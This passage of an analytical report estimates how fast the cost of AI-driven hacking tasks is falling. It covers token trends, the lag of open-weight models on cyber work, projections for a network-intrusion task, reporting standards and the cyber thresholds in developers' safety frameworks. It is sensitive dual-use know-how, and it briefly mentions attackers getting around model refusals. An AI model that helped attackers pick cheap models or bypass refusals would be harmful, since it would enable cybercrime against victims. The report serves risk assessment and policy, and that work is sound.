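| Cheaper hardware | 1.43x | 1.43x |
| Competition | 1.15x | 2.5x |
| Total | 5.3x | 11.7x |

The algorithmic part is almost the same in both columns, and nearly all the difference comes from competition. The price decline from competition is the least likely to last, because providers can't keep lowering prices by cutting their profit once it reaches zero.

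The hardware figure of 1.43 is also slightly uncertain, since it is based on an assumed 30% annual fall in hardware costs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts the hardware part at about 1.3x, which would raise the algorithmic part for the science questions to about 3.5x.

#### Other estimates

Erol and colleagues found that, between May 2024 and February 2025, the frontier cost-of-pass halved every 2.6 months on one set of mathematics problems and every 7.1 months on AIME. These rates are equivalent to 24.5-fold and 3.2-fold drops a year. Because the frontier includes an expert's fee for problems that no model could solve, part of the fall came from models solving problems for the first time rather than solving the same problems more cheaply.

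The slowest estimates come from *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026), which groups models by price. Token prices halved every 1.10 years in the cheapest group and every 1.55 years in the middle group, falling by factors of about 1.9 and 1.6 a year. These rates probably understate the fall in the cost of a task, because neither group holds capability fixed. A cheap model in 2026 may do far more per token than a cheap model in 2024.

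More recent estimates of how fast the cost of a given capability falls are closer to those of Gundlach and colleagues. In February 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost falls by very roughly 5x to 10x a year. In September, Roodman and Bye of Epoch AI estimated that AI's price falls by 13x a year.

### Evidence from hacking tasks

No published study seems to track the full cost of a fixed set of hacking tasks over several years. The evidence is better on how many tokens each success takes and how soon cheaper models match more expensive ones.

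#### Fewer tokens per exploit

Xiao and colleagues counted the tokens that four generations of Claude models used in successful attacks on SCONE-bench's smart contracts. The median fell by 70.2% in just under six months. An attacker would therefore get about 3.4 times as many exploits from the same number of tokens (1 / (1 − 0.702)).

The reported average fall of 22% per generation is inconsistent with the reported total fall of 70.2%. There are three steps between four generations, and three falls of 22% leave 0.78³, or 47%, of the original tokens, which is a total fall of 53%. A total fall of 70.2% requires about 33% per step. The 22% figure probably came from dividing 65.8%, the slightly different total in the chart's caption, by three instead of finding the compound rate.

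The difference becomes large over a year. Tokens per exploit would fall by a factor of 4.4 if they dropped 22% every two months, and by a factor of 11 if the 70.2% drop repeated every six months.

Both rates cover only part of the cost. The count excludes failed runs, so it doesn't reflect the success rate. A newer model may also cost more per token, as in the FrontierMath example. Xiao and colleagues estimated tokens by dividing the number of characters by four, which is accurate enough to show a trend but not to calculate what a run would cost.

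#### How soon open-weight models catch up

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. On the cyber ranges, GLM-5.2 was nearly seven months behind. AISI therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

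Other measurements roughly agree. In *Data Insights*, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged by 6 to 7 months in cyber skills in October, when the best of them was GLM-5.3. For AI capabilities in general, Epoch AI found that the lag had averaged four months since January. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still well behind the strongest closed American models.

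The lag predicts when an attacker will be able to run a capability on private computers, where account bans can't stop them. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November 2026, so a lag of 4 to 7 months would put an open-weight equivalent between March and June 2027. AISI warns against assuming that the pattern will hold, because it measured the lag before open-weight models had matched the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

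AISI also compared costs on the short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time:

| Closed model | Cost per task | Open-weight model | Cost per task | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 | 45 |

Extrapolating these ratios to yearly trends would be a mistake. A 2.5-fold fall in four months equals 15x a year, and a 45-fold fall in five months equals about 9,000x. The second figure mostly reflects DeepSeek's low prices, and it applies only to tasks that both models can solve reliably. On The Last Ones, a longer cyber range, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so an attacker couldn't replace Opus 4.5 with V4-Pro there at a forty-fifth of the cost.

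The costs are based on the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers and may have paid different prices. Future open-weight models may not be as cheap. The Decoder expected Kimi K3, due in late July, to come closer to the best closed models but cost much more than other open-weight models.

### Projecting the $965 task

The projection starts from C₀, the cost today. If the cost falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years it is

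C(t) = C₀ / r^t

For Irregular's network challenge, C₀ is $965. The slow rate is the 1.7x that Gundlach and colleagues found for the lowest scores on the science questions. The middle rate is the 5.3x they found across all those questions, with its 90% interval in brackets. The fast rate is Epoch AI's 13x from September 2026.

| Yearly fall | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
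| Slow: 1.7x | $740 | $568 | $334 |
| Middle: 5.3x | $419 ($284 to $617) | $182 ($84 to $394) | $34 ($7 to $161) |
| Fast: 13x | $268 | $74 | $6 |

The projections start from the date Irregular ran the test. The slow and fast projections differ by a factor of about 8 after one year and nearly 60 after two. A one-year forecast can therefore be useful, but a two-year forecast is so wide that it ranges from a trivial cost to a serious expense.

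It can be more helpful to ask when the cost will drop below what a criminal could earn. The waiting time for a threshold V is

t = ln(C₀ / V) / ln(r)

Suppose an average break-in brings in $100. The cost falls to that level after about 11 months at the fast rate, 16 months at the middle rate and more than four years at the slow rate.

The bracketed band covers only the uncertainty in one trend, which comes from science questions. The starting cost is just as uncertain. If the $965 came from 5 successes in 120 runs, its 95% interval is $425 to about $2,900, which at the middle rate falls to between $80 and $546 after a year. Irregular also measured only one model, with a limit of 1,000 rounds per run. Another model or a lower limit might have been cheaper, so the true fixed-capability cost may have started below $965.

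The projection could also underestimate how fast the cost will fall. A price trend at a fixed score tracks the cost of equal performance, so it leaves out the saving when a new model raises the success rate from 4% to 50%. For this task, that improvement would by itself cut the cost by a factor of 20. Such a jump isn't guaranteed to happen on schedule, but models have made similar ones on several hacking tests.

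### Counting the same saving twice

A forecaster might multiply the 5.3x annual fall in cost by the 11x annual saving in tokens from SCONE-bench. The result, about 60x, would reduce the $965 to $16 after a year, instead of the $182 given by the fall in cost alone.

This counts the token saving twice, because Gundlach and colleagues multiplied each model's token prices by the tokens it used to complete the benchmark. If a new model reached the same score with half the tokens, the 5.3x already includes that saving.

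A separate trend in token use should be combined only with a trend in the price per token, and both have to come from the same models. Du's cheapest group became 1.9x cheaper per token each year, but the models that saved tokens on SCONE-bench were expensive Claude models, whose prices may not follow that trend. In the FrontierMath example, the price per token rose, so combining the 8.6-fold saving in tokens with an assumed fall in token prices would have given the wrong answer.

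The safest method is to calculate each model's total cost per success, find the lowest cost at each date, and fit a trend to those lowest costs. The forecaster can then use the three parts to explain the trend, but doesn't need to multiply them again.

### What breaks a projection

Prices often move in steps. According to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% on July 30, 2026, to 20 cents per million input tokens. Any attack using Luna became up to five times cheaper, though the model had not improved. A line fitted to prices on either side of that date would misrepresent the one-time cut as steady progress.

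Prices can also rise. Gundlach and colleagues excluded models priced at zero because they thought these were promotional offers. They also excluded some price increases, which generally happened when cheap providers stopped offering an old model. Those exclusions make sense for measuring technical progress, but an attacker has to pay whatever price is available. The frontier that Erol and colleagues calculate can never rise, because it assumes that every model stays available at its original price.

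General price trends are also a poor guide to the price of re-read text, which makes up most of an agent's tokens. Gundlach and colleagues left re-read text out of their costs for the science questions, where it hardly matters. For the programming tasks, where it does matter, they had no historical prices for it and used current ones. Yet Anthropic's September price cut for re-read text alone lowered the cost of the standard agent described earlier by about 40%.

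A chip shortage could slow the fall in prices. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply. Capacity for running agents had grown 4.6x in a year, according to Epoch AI. If demand grows faster than that, providers that make their models more efficient can keep the savings as profit instead of lowering prices. Attackers who run an open-weight model privately face the same shortage, because they have to buy or rent the same chips.

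#### When the benchmark stops measuring the attack

Benchmarks may overstate how capable cheap models are. Developers often train small models to imitate the output of large ones, a method called distillation. Epoch AI notes that heavily distilled models seem to do disproportionately well on benchmarks and to be more brittle elsewhere. Developers may also accidentally train models on benchmark questions. In both cases, the cost of a high score falls faster than the cost of hacking an unfamiliar network. Models below a certain size may also be unable to work well as agents, however they are trained, which would eventually slow the decline in cost.

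A model with a lower price per token can still cost more per task if it uses more tokens. In AISI's tests, V4-Pro cost 1/71 as much as Opus 4.5 when both used 100 million tokens on a cyber range, but 1/45 as much on the short tasks that both solved. If the mix of tokens was similar in both tests, V4-Pro used about 60% more tokens than Opus 4.5 on each short task. V4-Pro was still far cheaper, but using that many more tokens could cancel out a smaller price advantage.

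Targets also change while the test stays the same. A disclosed flaw gets cheaper to exploit each year, but more companies install the patch over time. If the cost of a run falls tenfold while the share of systems with the flaw falls from 10% to 1%, a break-in costs as much as before. New flaws keep appearing, so patching doesn't protect everyone. A price trend measures what the skill costs, so an estimate of real attacks also needs a current figure for the share of systems with the flaw.

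### Rerun the same private tasks on every new model

Testers could replace much of this guesswork by keeping a fixed, private set of hacking tasks and running it on each important new model. The set should include easy tasks, tasks that models solve only occasionally, and tasks that no model can solve yet. It should also cover different stages of an attack, because finding flaws may get cheaper at a different rate from moving through a network.

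Testers should include cheap and open-weight models even when they set no records, because the cheapest model that succeeds determines the cost of a fixed capability. If they record each run's tokens by type, they can reprice old results without new runs. They should also mark models that are no longer available, so that readers don't take those models' prices as current.

If testers change the agent software and the model together, they can't tell which of them lowered the cost. It would be better to test each new model twice, once with the original software and once with the best software available. The first test isolates the model's effect on cost, and the second gives a figure closer to what an attacker would pay.

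Testers who use a closed model send every task to its provider, so to keep the tasks private they would need an agreement that the provider won't train on them. They could run open-weight models on their own computers.

Running the $965 task 120 times at $40.18 a run would cost a manageable sum of about $4,800 per model. As the success rate rises, testers need fewer runs to reach the same relative precision. For unsolved tasks, the rule of three gives a lower limit on the cost of a success, and the first success shows roughly when models became able to solve the task.

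After a few rounds, the records would show whether a falling cost came from cheaper tokens, shorter runs or a higher success rate. They would also show how many months passed before an open-weight model could do each task, and at what price. Running a public benchmark alongside the private set would test for memorized answers. If the cost per success fell tenfold on the public tasks but only threefold on private tasks of similar difficulty, much of the apparent progress on the public tasks would probably not carry over to real targets.

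## Reporting the figures and using them in risk decisions

A published cost per success is useful to readers only if they can recalculate it and see what it leaves out. The table lists what a study should report, with example entries from an invented study in which an agent tries to take over a small company network.

| What to report | What readers can't tell without it | Invented study |
| --- | --- | --- |
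| Task and success test | Which part of an attack the figure covers, and whether the agent really succeeded | Take administrator control of 12 undefended machines, starting from an employee's login. A script checks that the agent copied a file only an administrator can open |
| Model and date | Whether the result is out of date | Model X with a standard command-line agent, October 2026 |
| Number of runs | Whether the success rate could be luck | 200 runs, 10 successes (5%) |
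| Caps | Whether the agent was stuck or just ran out of budget | 20 million tokens or 8 hours per run |
| Tokens by type | What the same work would cost at other prices | Mean per run: 300,000 new input, 9 million re-read, 100,000 output |
| Prices | Why the cost differs from another study's | $5, $0.50 and $25 per million |
| Failed runs | Whether the cost includes them | 100 gave up and 60 hit the token cap, all included |
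| Refusals | Whether the model couldn't do the task or wouldn't | 30, at almost no cost, counted as failures |
| Human help | How much labor the token bill leaves out | One hour of setup, none during runs |
| Clock | Which part of the attack the time covers | From first prompt to copied file. Median of successful runs: 3 hours |
| Intervals | How far off the figures could be | Success rate 2.4% to 9.0%, cost per success $94 to $351 |

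With these entries, a reader can check the main result:

mean cost per run = 0.3 × $5 + 9 × $0.50 + 0.1 × $25 = $8.50

expected cost per success = $8.50 / 0.05 = $170

Excluding the 30 runs that ended in refusal raises the success rate to 5.9% and the mean cost per run to $10, so the cost per success stays at $170. Someone who got around the refusals would therefore save time but hardly any money.

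Irregular's own figures of $224 and $965 meet only part of this standard. Irregular published the costs per run and the turn caps, but not the model's name, the number of runs, the token counts or the number of refusals.

### What developers publish

Developers release most major models with a system card, which describes the model's abilities, risks and test results. According to Irregular, these cards typically report success rates with little or no analysis of cost. It names the Claude Sonnet 4.5 card and the GPT-5.2 update as notable exceptions.

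The GPT-5.2 update gives the cost per success directly. For Sonnet 4.5, readers must divide the mean cost per trial on CyberGym by the success rate to get it. The result is pooled over many flaws, so it doesn't show how much a success on a hard flaw costs.

A model or system card that gives no costs can still state the limits on tokens, turns, spending and time. AISI wants developers to disclose these limits. It said in March 2026 that some organizations do, but that the practice wasn't yet consistent.

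### Cost and scale in safety frameworks

Companies' safety frameworks set capability levels at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, the company must sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before deploying a model that reaches the "High" level. A model that reaches the "Critical" level also needs safeguards during development.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the cyber thresholds of three leading companies. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) covers more companies, including Meta and the coding start-up Magic. The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps the cyber wording that both papers quote.

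| Framework | Cyber threshold | What testers could measure | What the wording leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google, 2026 | "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale" | Cost, success rate and throughput, as inputs to an estimate of harm | How much harm is "severe" |
| OpenAI's High level, 2025 | "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | Successes per day and human hours per target | How large an increase counts |
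| Meta, 2025 | Automated takeover of a fully patched company network, quickly or "for significantly less than cost of services on black market" | Cost and time per success | Whose prices, and how much less |
| Magic, 2024 | An expert's cost of finding zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure falls at least tenfold | Cost per validated finding, with and without AI | Which software, and which costs |

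Magic's threshold is the easiest to test because it contains a number, but the result would depend on which costs the tester counts. In the WordPress search described earlier, agents found flaws for about $20 each in tokens, a fifth of the average $101 bounty. With the labor of checking included, each flaw cost $70 to $120, so there was little or no saving. The bounty is also only a rough guide to what it costs a human to find a flaw.

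Magic's second test is whether a malicious actor with an undergraduate's skills, three months and $1 million in compute would have a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. Testers could give students that much time and compute to attack a simulated power network, but they would still have to decide what counts as a substantial chance.

OpenAI's High level is the only one in the table that mentions scaling directly. The throughput tests described earlier could show whether a model removes a bottleneck, such as the hours people spend on each target. But a model can also reach the High level by automating either attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws, and neither criterion includes a cost. OpenAI explained the High level in a post about its safeguards, which described working zero-day exploits and help with stealthy intrusions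 but didn't mention scale.

The Critical level covers a model that can develop zero-day exploits for many hardened, critical systems without human help. The definition doesn't distinguish between an exploit that costs $100 and one that costs $10 million. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out this level for its upcoming model Astra, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments.

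Google's threshold is about harm, so no single test can show whether a model has reached it. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind built their evaluation method around the cost of attacks, but the company's threshold doesn't mention cost. Its baseline is a world without generative AI. Jackson and colleagues warn that comparing each new model only with earlier models can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal.

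Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no cyber threshold. An earlier version listed cyberattacks as a possible serious risk but left the threshold undecided, and version 3.0 dropped the category in February 2026. Anthropic's standard for cyber risk is in a separate compliance framework, which has capability tiers for cyber offense and other risks.

Anthropic and Google both use cost in their thresholds for automated AI research. Anthropic asks whether models could replace its research staff at a cost "within a factor of 5", and Google asks whether models could do a research team's work at "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs". Both companies could write a similar condition for cyberattacks. OpenAI's 2023 draft had a condition based on time, under which a model could count as high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key hacking tasks. OpenAI later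 removed it, and Jackson and colleagues couldn't find out why.

Vague wording also weakens enforcement. According to Anterola and colleagues, California's AI safety law, SB 53, penalizes developers for breaking their own frameworks, not for falling short of a common standard.

#### A common minimum

Anterola and colleagues propose a shared minimum for all companies. Companies would apply stronger safeguards to a model if it completed AISI's range The Last Ones at a rate distinguishable from zero, using fixed agent software and a cap of 100 million tokens. Higher levels would cover finding flaws without human help and breaking into hardened networks.

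To stop one lucky run from deciding the result, the proposal requires the lower end of the exact 95% interval to be above zero. This doesn't work, because a single success puts it above zero. With 1 success in 10 runs, the lower end is 0.25%. Requiring the lower end to exceed a stated rate, such as 1%, would fix this. The proposal also sets the number of runs in advance, which matters because a model with a true success rate of 5% has a 40% chance of triggering the rule in 10 runs and a 92% chance in 50.

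### How the figures enter a risk model

A risk model estimates how much harm attackers would do with a given AI model. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* multiplies four quantities:

expected annual harm = A × n × p × D

A is the number of attackers, n is the number of attempts each makes in a year, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D is the damage from a successful attempt. The researchers built nine such models, for attacks ranging from phishing to state espionage, and estimated each quantity with and without AI.

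They split p, the probability that an attack succeeds, into the probabilities of its steps, all of which have to succeed. If each of five steps has a 60% chance of success, given that the earlier steps worked, the whole attack has a 7.8% chance. Raising one step to 90% increases that to 11.7%. A model can therefore become excellent at one step without making the whole attack likely to succeed.

Cost isn't one of the four quantities, but it affects how many people attack and how often. If money is the only limit, an attacker with a yearly budget B who pays c per attempt makes B/c attempts, so

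successes per attacker = (B / c) × p = B / (expected cost per success)

Cost per success can therefore replace both n and p, and multiplying by p again would count the failures twice. If 100 attackers each spend $10,000 a year at $965 per success, they succeed about 1,040 times in total. At $50,000 of damage per success, the harm is about $52 million a year. A real estimate would need the cost of a successful attack on a defended target rather than a laboratory figure.

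Attackers are often limited by something other than money, such as working time. The ransomware group described earlier makes 20 attacks a year per member, which is about 100 working hours per attack if each member works 2,000 hours a year. Cheaper tokens wouldn't reduce those hours, but if agents halved them, n could double.

#### The weakest inputs

Tests inform success probability more directly than any other input. Nine cybersecurity experts, out of 43 invited, estimated how being able to solve particular Cybench and BountyBench tasks would change a ransomware attack. Their estimates varied much less for the chances of success than for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, partly because a probability can't exceed 100%.

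Human experts gave these estimates for only one of the nine models. For the other eight, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts. When they compared the two methods on the ransomware model, the AI's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of the other quantities were up to 70% lower. The two methods' estimates of the increase in total risk could therefore differ by more than a factor of ten.

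In the AI estimates, the number of attempts per attacker was also never the main reason for a change in risk. That finding is worth rechecking because small groups used agents against hundreds of targets in the 2026 campaigns.

Better experts wouldn't make up for the lack of data, because attackers rarely reveal how often they fail, and victims often hide attacks or never notice them. Average damage is hard to estimate because a few disasters may account for much of the total. In the nine models, the researchers also assume that attackers get full access to the AI and that defenders don't adapt. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

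Anterola and colleagues add a multiplier for how widely a company releases a model. They calculate that the company would have to limit access to about 1.5% of the public-release level to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. Public release would therefore add about $67 billion a year.

That result rests on an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. If the added harm changes in proportion, it could range from $13 billion to $133 billion, and the permitted level of access would fall from 7.5% to 0.75% as the harm rises. The attack volumes, success rates and release multipliers are the researchers' own illustrative values. They consider the evidence weakest on how well restricting a release works, which a company needs to know when it chooses between public and restricted access.

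The $1 billion limit, which comes from SB 53, is also a poor match for the model because it applies to a single incident, while the model adds up a year of attacks.

### Should a threshold be in dollars?

Irregular argues that a cost limit can reflect what real attackers can afford, whereas a success rate depends partly on where the tester happened to stop each run. A dollar threshold would also catch a drop in cost that success rates miss. If a new model succeeds as often as the old one but cuts the cost of an attack from $100,000 to $1,000, many more people can afford the attack.

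Suppose a company decides to add safeguards when a network takeover costs less than $300. The invented study's best estimate is $170, but its interval runs from $94 to $351. A cautious company would act when the low end of the interval falls below $300, and could pay for more runs to be more certain. Irregular also recommends a safety margin, because attackers may have better agents than the testers.

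The main practical problem with a dollar threshold is that prices change. If the provider halved all its prices, the $170 takeover would cost $85, so a model that was above a $100 limit at release could fall below it without any change in its abilities. Google reassesses later versions of a model when they gain meaningful new capabilities, so a price cut alone wouldn't trigger a reassessment. A company with a dollar threshold would need to use the token counts from its old tests to recalculate their cost whenever prices changed.

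Attackers' costs also differ from the testers'. A skilled group may have cheaper tools, and a novice may not be able to reproduce the test setup at all. A cost limit alone does not account for the danger from a state that can risk only a few attempts. Under a better threshold, either a low cost per success or a high chance of success within three tries could trigger safeguards.

Publishing the figures could help attackers choose a model or a type of target. The risk is probably small for an average cost on a private test, since an attacker can learn about the same thing by spending a few hundred dollars. It is larger for a detailed comparison of agent setups, which could save attackers the work of testing the setups themselves. Testers can publish everything in the reporting table while withholding the prompts, the agent's code and the details of unpatched flaws.

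If even the costs seem too sensitive to publish, an outside reviewer can check them privately. Under its policy, Anthropic can remove information from its public risk reports if people could exploit it to cause harm, but it must disclose that it has done so. If the removals are significant and the report covers its most capable models, at least one outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version and publish a judgment on whether the removals were justified.
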